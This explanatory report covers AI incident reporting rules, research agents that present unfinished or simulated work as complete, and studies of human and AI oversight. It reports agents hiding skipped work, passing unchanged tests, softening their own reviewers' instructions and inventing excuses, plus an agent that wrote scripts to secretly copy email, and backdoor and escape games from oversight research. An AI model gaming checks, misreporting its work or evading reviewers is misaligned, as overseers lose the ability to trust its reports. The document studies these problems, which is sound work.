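All four deadlines start when the developer knows something, so the total delay before the authorities hear about an incident is

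$$\text{total delay} = \text{discovery lag} + \text{reporting time}$$

and the deadline limits only the reporting time. If a developer takes 200 days to discover an incident, New York could receive the report on day 203 and California on day 215, both within the law. If the developer never discovers it, it owes no report. A deadline is more useful when a company knows about an incident but delays telling anyone, as OpenAI did for at least 29 days after it learned of the Medicare breach.

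A reporting duty that depends on what a company knows can also make careful companies look worse. Suppose two companies' agents each cause 20 reportable incidents. One company reads every transcript and reports all 20, while the other reads a tenth of its transcripts and reports two. The filings would make the first company's agents look ten times as dangerous. New York's wording helps a little, because a developer can't wait until it is certain, but evidence in an unread log probably doesn't trigger the reporting deadline. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes the related point that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

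A legal duty to look for problems could shorten the discovery lag, and Europe has gone further toward imposing one. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under the code of practice, developers monitor their models after release, give independent evaluators access to them, and look for serious incidents in outside sources, including social media and incident databases. Once someone at the company has read a post that CLTR found on X, that post could therefore start the deadline for a report to the EU.

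California relies more on transparency. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and follow these procedures. They must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. These provisions mostly help reveal problems that someone already knows about.

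None of these rules requires a developer's monitoring to catch a minimum share of misbehavior. An auditor could estimate the share it catches by planting test cases or by having experts examine a random sample of transcripts. An audit that only checked whether the company had followed its written procedures would miss anything the procedures weren't designed to find.

### Voluntary disclosures in 2026

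By December 2026, the public had learned very little from legally required reports. California exempts these reports from its public records law and doesn't have to publish anonymized summaries until 2027. New York's reporting requirement hadn't taken effect. The best-known incidents became public through victims, journalists and the companies themselves. For example, Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins on September 18, about four months after they happened, when The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

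OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior in September and announced a new system for disclosing such incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On November 18 the company described another case, which Hindustan Times dates to a few weeks earlier. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. Probably none of the rules in the table would have required a report, since no email was copied. The disclosure is valuable because it warned others of a problem before it did any damage.

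A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may turn out to be trivial or parts of the same event, but they far outnumber the 1,664 incidents the observatory had recorded by late August. Probably few of them appear in its data, because when an agent goes wrong inside a developer's own training or testing, there is no outside user to post a screenshot.

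## Research agents that oversell their work

Incident counts mostly miss agents that present unfinished research as finished, because their users have no reason to post a screenshot. Ryan Greenblatt described this kind of misbehavior in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research. He had mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often letting them work alone for long periods on tasks that are hard to do and hard to check. The models skipped parts of the work, stopped early and sometimes cheated, and their reports made this hard to see.

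### A replication with parts missing

Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project on the reversal curse, the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. He asked it to reproduce the original paper and then test some further ideas, and told it that it was working autonomously and should be thorough. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the project, or did less than he had asked, without noting this in its output.

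Someone who reads only an agent's final report typically sees a long list of completed work, sometimes with check marks. A limitations section may mention missing work without making clear that the agent skipped a step. Suppose the user asked for an experiment on three language models and the agent ran it on one. The report might leave the other two "for future work", a phrase that careful scientists also use. To notice the omission, the reader has to compare the report with the original instructions item by item.

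Spot checks may not help much, because Greenblatt found that the models tended to skip the trickier parts, where nobody can see at a glance whether the work is complete. If 4 of a project's 20 parts are missing, checking three at random has about a 51% chance of finding a missing one. But a busy user will probably check the parts easiest to check, and will find nothing wrong if all four gaps are elsewhere.

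Passing tests can be just as misleading. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could run several operations at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. Greenblatt found the problem when he tried the program and it didn't work.

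Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its context window being five times as long. He saw it cheat much more, though he had also begun giving it tasks on which models are more likely to cheat. On some types of task, it cheated well over half the time. For example, a model building a software attack may reasonably simulate one stage while it works on another, but models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a complete success.

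### Why training might reward looking finished

Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking: the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He suspects that it comes mostly from a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than from one coherent goal. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of work that is hard to check.

A simple model shows how good the grading would have to be. Suppose an honest report on partly finished work earns a score of *h*. A report that claims completion earns 1 if the grader misses the gap and *c* if the grader notices it, which happens with probability *q*. Claiming completion then earns more on average when

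$$(1-q)+q\,c>h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q<\frac{1-h}{1-c}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a gap scores *h* = 0.7, while a false claim scores *c* = 0.2 if detected and 1 if not. Overselling then scores higher on average unless graders notice at least 37.5% of the gaps. Cutting the score for a detected false claim to zero lowers that threshold only to 30%. Graders with good automatic tests could easily notice that share of the gaps in code, but they might not in a long research report.

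Opus 4.5 may also have stopped early because it learned in training that exceeding its text limit meant failing the task. It often finished just before reaching that limit. This could explain why it stopped, but not why it didn't report what was missing.

The hypothesis fits the observation that the models skipped work mostly in the parts that are hardest to check. It remains a guess, because Greenblatt couldn't see how Anthropic had graded the models. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with a better grader than the other, and comparing how often each oversells its work.

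### Admitting the gap when asked

If a user asks one of these models whether it completed all the instructions, it typically says at once that it didn't. This is evidence against scheming. Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent, and he doesn't think they have coherent misaligned goals.

The distinction from lying is not entirely clear, since he does say a model lied when it falsely claimed to have finished its checklist. Models were also less frank with AI reviewers than with him. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often invented excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit. So having software ask the question automatically doesn't work as well as having a person ask it.

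An AI company employee who commented on Redwood Research's essay argued that the models were following learned habits rather than a strategy, and that this made the problem less frightening than scheming and easier to detect. The employee also admitted that they had probably underestimated the problem's importance. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit what they did when asked directly. He was less confident that anyone would know if a model covered up its mistakes very rarely.

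A user who suspects the problem may easily detect it by asking a pointed question, but a user who is satisfied with the report probably won't ask one. When Greenblatt asked how the converted program worked, the model didn't mention the missing parts, and it admitted them only when he asked whether it had actually made the conversion. Another model built a set of test questions that gave away part of their answers. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then identified the flaw immediately when he asked if it noticed any issues.

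### Four problems with AI reviewers

A second AI can ask some of these questions. In Greenblatt's experience, a reviewer that has instructions to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups gives a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. On harder work he kept running into four problems:

- Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much milder reviews.
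- Misleading write-ups fooled reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers missed cheating much more often if nobody had told them what kind to look for.
- A reviewer's rating could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because agents that cheat and exaggerate get less done but produce work that looks better.

The last problem can arise even if the reviewer is good at comparing similar pieces of work. In this invented example, the reviewer rates honest runs accurately but overrates cheating ones by 50 points:

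| Run | Real progress | Reviewer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, weaker | 50 | 50 |
| Honest, stronger | 70 | 70 |
| Cheating, weaker | 20 | 70 |
| Cheating, stronger | 40 | 90 |

The reviewer correctly ranks the two honest runs against each other, and likewise the two cheating runs. Across all four runs, however, the correlation between rating and progress is about −0.2. A user who keeps the highest-rated run gets 40 points of progress when 70 were available.

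Keeping the best-looking of several attempts can make this worse, as best-of-N sampling does when the scorer rates bad answers higher. If each run has a 20% chance of cheating and a cheating run always looks best, the run selected from five will have cheated 67% of the time. Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he selected among several attempts, though he acknowledges that large tasks may be more prone to cheating anyway.

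Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the agents had already used periodic reviews to guide their work. He suspects the work had become better at passing reviews in general. With reviewers and instructions tailored to his problems, he resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another. This required his own judgment and slowed the work, so a user without his experience would probably have done worse.

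### How far one user's experience goes

Greenblatt relies mostly on his own use of two models, and he didn't count how often each failure occurred across a defined set of tasks. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. But his experience is valuable because he is one of the few users who know what they asked for, examine the results closely and can question the models afterwards.

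A reader of Redwood Research's essay asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The models' quick admissions suggest that they could recognize at least some of the gaps, but a model may have noticed a gap only when the question prompted it to look again, not when it wrote the report. Models also sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there are some. A fair test would ask the same question of models that had finished the work and models that hadn't, and compare their answers.

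Anthropic's system cards give a more favorable impression, and Greenblatt says those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 covers honesty and includes a comprehensive alignment assessment. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measurements, and suspects that commercial incentives may also play a role. Automated audits also have trouble simulating long research projects like his.

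Anthropic and Greenblatt could both be right if models misbehave mostly on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Suppose each model misbehaves on 30% of tasks that are very hard for it and on 2% of easier ones. Tasks that were very hard for one model are easier for a more capable successor, so the misbehavior rate on a test made of those tasks drops from 30% to 2%. But if users give the successor work that is very hard for it, they'll still see misbehavior 30% of the time.

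### The forecast and later models

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. The forecast is for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling, and he thought similar problems would very likely persist in the work that is hardest to check.

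The evidence since then is encouraging, but much of it comes from Anthropic. The announcement of Claude Opus 4.8, which Willison quotes, says the model is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Early testers also found it more likely to flag uncertainty about its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports no new concerning alignment properties. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says Opus 5 is better at checking its own work, and that developers should drop their older instructions to verify because they make it check too much.

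In the realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, however, Opus 4.8 still made false claims about its work. The fourfold improvement concerns flaws in code, which are usually easier to check than research conclusions. These results don't settle the forecast, which runs until April 2027.

### Two papers rejected by the experts

Even if an agent reports its work honestly, the user still has to judge whether the work is good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8 and had an author of the original paper grade the result like a conference submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra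 computing power for experiments and web access.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also surveyed the literature and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. But David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

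The first question was whether researchers can control a language model's individual personality traits by changing its weights. The agent trained models on text typical of traits such as cheerfulness, then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A non-specialist would see the count go up and conclude that the method worked. Africa called the measure potentially circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will naturally use cheerful words. A gloomy answer could also score well if it used enough of the listed words.

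Africa also noticed that the agent had compared its changes with random ones but not with the effect of training on ordinary instructions, so its results might partly reflect training in general. The five main traits looked hand-picked, and the results didn't hold up when the agent expanded the list to ten. The agent also failed to produce harmful behavior in its models. Africa blamed this largely on small, homemade training sets, since such behavior is already hard to produce, but an outsider might find the failure reassuring.

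The second agent had to design an alarm that warns when changes in the data worsen the predictions of models that work from tables of data. It tried several signals from inside one such model, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". He agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its narrower finding was probably correct. A reader without that experience would have had trouble telling how much of the conclusion to believe.

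The agent also proposed its own alarm and reported that it beat two established methods, Detectron and D3M. Nguyen recognized the alarm as either an existing method or part of another one, but he couldn't tell which because the paper described it in two incompatible ways. The agent had also written its own version of D3M, although the original code was public, so its alarm may have beaten only a weaker version of the method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes.

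Readers could spot some faults without special knowledge. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both reviewers found the writing dense and confusing. An outsider could have disliked the papers for those reasons and still believed their results.

### Honest reports of weak research

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Nguyen praised the second paper's honesty and said it sometimes even overstated its limitations. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every instance.

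This is much better conduct than Greenblatt described, but the comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.8 is a newer model, the main agent was explicitly told to check, and scientific papers are expected to list limitations. Both agents did oversell their work in one milder way. Their final reports cited an outside AI reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, even though the agents' other AI reviewers had been far more critical.

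Those other reviewers did fairly well. One of them saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' objections, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. Since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers would have to include some good papers to test whether the reviewer can tell them from bad ones.

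The agents also stopped early. The first one had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both left more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had little sense of how much they could do in the time available. Greenblatt might instead see a learned tendency to finish early, and the same log could fit either explanation.

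The team also gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different agent software, and that agent showed many of the same weaknesses. But it found a real dataset with natural changes and honestly reported a negative result. It used up its budget in just over two days, so not all such agents stop with money left over.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Bias could have affected the scores, but it can't explain problems such as the circular measure or the homemade version of D3M.

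Africa and Nguyen had worked on these questions for months before they saw the agents' answers, but most people give an agent a research question because they haven't answered it themselves. A company that received the second paper might have installed the alarm because of its comparison with D3M, and learned how weak the alarm was only after it missed a real change in the data.

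## Judging work that reviewers cannot fully check

Most reviewers, unlike David Africa and Viet Nguyen, haven't spent months on the question they are judging, and nobody can count the mistakes they miss in work that nobody understands. Researchers get around this by using tasks with known answers. They hide the answer from the reviewers, give them less time, information or skill than the task needs, and measure how much wrong work they accept:

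$$\text{wrong answers accepted}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that reviewers call correct}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Each of these handicaps reproduces only part of the real problem. A reviewer who missed a mistake in three minutes might find it in an hour, but one without the right training might not find it in a month. An experiment with hurried reviewers is therefore better evidence about a busy office than about research that few people can follow.

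### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually through a preference model that predicts their ratings.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether they were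 judging a model from before or after the training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Reviewers' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Imitated ratings of such arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | Imitated preferences from general chats | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

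Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's faulty programs were more tangled, so reviewers relied on their tests instead of reading the code. The programs often passed because the model had been trained to pass tests like these. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. A model trained this way can learn to satisfy hurried reviewers without planning to deceive them.

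Suppose half of all programs are wrong and reviewers accept 80% of the correct ones. For somebody who uses whatever passes review, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would rise from 27% to 37% at the rates in the last row.

### Bugs in the original experiment

The 2024 results now look much less reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may have caused a significant portion of the findings. In the reading task, the bugs kept the model from learning to answer correctly, so it had to raise its score by being persuasive. In the programming task, the software truncated about 35% of the problems before the model saw them.

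Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups, the one in the table's second row, with a newer model and the bugs fixed. Training then appeared to make the model much more accurate, and they found no evidence that it learned to mislead. The second row is no longer reliable evidence, and the other two setups need a rerun. But Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

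*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports that general claim. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also substantially increased four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Reviewers probably do better on tasks the model can learn to do properly, because correct answers also win approval. On tasks that are too hard for the model, which are also where reviewers most need help, a convincing wrong answer may be the best it can produce.

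### AI critics for code

A second model can help reviewers by pointing out mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT at OpenAI to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. To get a set of known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into the code and describe each one. Contractors also rated critiques of the code without knowing who had written each critique.

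The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. However, contractors had already noticed all of these natural bugs during ChatGPT's training, so this part of the study can't show how well CriticGPT finds natural mistakes that people miss.

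The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who had no critique did so for 6% of the flawless answers they rated. Part of this difference may come from the critic selecting which answers people reviewed again, or from critiques that were persuasive but wrong.

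CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, and settings that made it catch more real bugs also made it report more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone and were about as thorough.

In this study, the gap between the reviewer and the work was small. The critic and ChatGPT started from the same underlying model, the code was short, and the contractors could usually follow a bug once it was pointed out. The method also relies on people who understand the work well enough to plant a subtle mistake in it. Such people are hard to find in a field that few people know, and a reviewer judging a badly designed experiment in that field may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

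### Debate between two models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. This is meant to help the judge recognize mistakes they couldn't find alone, because an opponent points them out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text.

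They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, right half the time and wrong the other half:

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate reduced human judges' error rate from 22% to 12%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers instead used a more persuasive consultant, who argues for one answer with no opponent. An agent reporting on its own work is in the same position as the consultant. This fits Ryan Greenblatt's experience of misleading write-ups fooling AI reviewers.

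The judges in this experiment lacked information but not skill. They could understand any sentence quoted from the story, and the software guaranteed that the quotation was real. But a quotation can't settle whether a statistical method suits some unusual data, and a judge may have to know the subject to follow either model's argument. Debate also needs a debater who notices the mistake, and when one model makes an unintentional error, its opponent may miss it for the same reason.

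### When the judge is the weaker model

How fast does this kind of help wear off as the judge falls behind? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. In one, Houdini hides a backdoor (a deliberate flaw) in a program and Guard inspects the code. In another, Guard judges a debate. They rated skill on the Elo scale from chess, on which the chance that Guard wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

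$$P(\text{Guard wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

If Houdini's rating in a game is 400 points above Guard's, Guard wins one time in 11. Skill at one game isn't the same as general ability, so the researchers also fitted lines showing how each side's rating in each game changed with the model's general rating. In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed about level, so a better judge helps a lot. In the backdoor game, Houdini's rating rose faster than Guard's, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

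"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates what happens if a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on up to a target 400 points above the first in general ability. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 66% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape. Guessing would give 50% in debate, so debate hardly helps the judge at this gap.

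These figures are extrapolations, and the one for backdoors looks especially shaky. In the games the models played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. All the judges were AI models, which did worse than people in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Every Houdini was told to win, so the estimates are probably too pessimistic for models that misbehave without trying to beat the reviewer.

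The result still points in the same direction as the other experiments. Help works well when the judge is nearly as capable as the author or lacks only a fact that somebody can verify, and it works less well as the skill gap grows. None of these studies tested people on work that was truly beyond them, because the researchers had to know the right answers.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

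In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes have a computer check a proof instead of judging the argument themselves. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

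Such a check shows very reliably that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions and assumptions, no matter how long the proof is, how badly the manuscript explains it, or whether any living person understands it. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step, but anyone can search for the word. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten Lean proofs OpenAI released in August didn't contain it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

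The computer can't check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a familiar-looking formula and prove something different. A faulty definition can also describe no object at all, which makes any claim about "every" such object true but uninformative. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* says of the August proofs that experts still had to validate the translation from ordinary mathematics into code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that people have to judge the assumptions and the significance.

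This still saves a lot of time. A specialist who would have needed weeks to check a 60-page proof may need only an afternoon to check the statement and its definitions. That remaining work takes expertise, but it doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main October results had a Lean proof, so most didn't have this protection. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. It also revised 14 others, some because of faulty proofs.

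Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on the website Retraction Watch, reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the problems. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. An internal audit can go through all the manuscripts in order, but outside experts read whatever interests them, so if they found the error, the papers they didn't read may be no better than the ones OpenAI withdrew.

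Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. OpenAI says it will fix errors quickly, publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public, withdraw what it can't repair, and add more Lean proofs. In the meantime, a wrong proof can remain in the collection even though every step is visible.

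Reviewers have to read work before they can judge it, and even an expert may not understand it. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favorite problems among OpenAI's results and couldn't understand the paper. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Sol's answer is weak evidence either way, because the model that produced the results may be much better at mathematics than Sol.

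OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each of the 372 families counts as one main result, about 216 results have no Lean proof, and the model produced them in the equivalent of about 650 hours. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take more than eight years of full-time work, and specialists are scarce and have their own research to do. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

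### Twice the code and no more reverts

Software companies have the same shortage of reviewers. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anybody merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there.

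By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Including those from new developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

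One would expect more faulty code to get through, and then more reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it. The share of reverts stayed flat, and even declined slightly. That could mean the code was sound. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, and the models themselves improved during the study. But somebody has to notice a fault before anybody can revert it. If $d$ is the share of merged changes with a serious fault, and $s$ is the share of those faults that somebody notices and reverts, then

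$$\text{revert rate}=d\times s$$

Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers catch and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and developers catch only a quarter of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes that leave a fault in the product has tripled, from 1% to 3%. It is plausible that developers would catch a smaller share of faults, because fewer people have read the code and know what it should do. Faults also take time to appear. The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the study ended.

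He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but that they can't rule out some harm.

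The company could find out by having good engineers re-examine, without time pressure, random samples of changes merged before and after the mandate. They would need about 1,140 changes from each period to reliably tell a 2% fault rate from a 4% one. At an hour per change, this would take one engineer more than a year, which is a small amount of work for a company that has just doubled its output.

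Review is thin at other companies too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations, many of them AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines in early 2024. For other code the figure was 46%, so reviewers commented less on all code and may have become less thorough. Part of the drop may reflect longer changes.

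Volunteers' projects show something similar. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though a maintainer can read code without leaving a comment. AI agents wrote 72% of the recorded review comments. People with little stake in a project's code are the least likely to know whether the AI got it right, yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved their AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

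### How a mistake shows itself

The danger of thin review depends on what else can expose a mistake. If a computer can check a proof, it will reject a wrong step immediately, however tired or unqualified the reviewer is. Only the statement being proved needs a careful human reader. Outside mathematics and some software, few kinds of work can be checked this way.

A **test** catches a mistake if somebody thought to test that case. Most ordinary bugs in code can be caught this way, which is one reason a company can double its output without an obvious disaster. Tests lose much of their value when the model has learned to pass them, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, where the reviewers' few simple tests resembled the ones the model had been rewarded for passing.

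Other mistakes, such as a wrong sales forecast, a faulty repair or a poor choice of supplier, can look fine to everyone until a **later outcome** reveals them. In the experiment in *RLHS* (2025), shoppers were slightly happier at first with an AI assistant trained on immediate approval than with one trained on simulated consequences, but their satisfaction with the first assistant dropped sharply once they learned how their purchases had turned out. A shopper can see that a product lacks a promised feature, but when a company's sales fall a year after an AI chose its prices, the fall could have many other causes.

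That leaves mistakes that only an expert can recognize, such as a measure that doesn't capture what it is meant to, or a comparison with the wrong alternative. Automated checks don't reject them, and the outcome may never come or may be impossible to interpret. A critic or a debater can point out such a mistake, but the reviewer has to know enough to see that the objection is right, so a gap in skill between reviewer and author does the most damage here.

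A single job usually contains several of these kinds of work. An agent that analyzes a drug trial might use a formula with a machine-checked proof and code that passes every test, and the next trial might even confirm its prediction. But if the agent compared the drug with a placebo when doctors already prescribe something better, only a specialist would ask why.

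## The argument that undisguised misbehavior will be caught in time

An agent that compares a new drug with the wrong alternative hasn't hidden anything, because its choice is there in the write-up for anyone to question. That openness is the basis for an optimistic argument: as long as models aren't scheming, people will catch their misbehavior in time. People rarely spell the argument out, but it needs five premises:

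1. A model that isn't scheming doesn't hide its misbehavior.
2. Misbehavior that a model doesn't hide leaves evidence, and someone examines it.
3. Whoever examines the evidence recognizes the misbehavior.
4. They recognize it before it does irreversible harm.
5. The developer then corrects the cause and not only the symptom.

### Learning from failures

Most engineering works the way the argument describes. Investigators find out why a plane crashed, manufacturers change the design, and flying gets safer even though nobody foresaw every fault. AI developers have begun to correct problems in a similar way. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users within days and later added tests for sycophancy. It also paused its long-running model until it had better safeguards.

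OpenAI presents that pause as an example of how developers should learn. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so a developer should start with limited access, monitor closely and be ready to pause or roll back. It says improving the model's results on tests built from the observed failures also led to safer behavior in real use.

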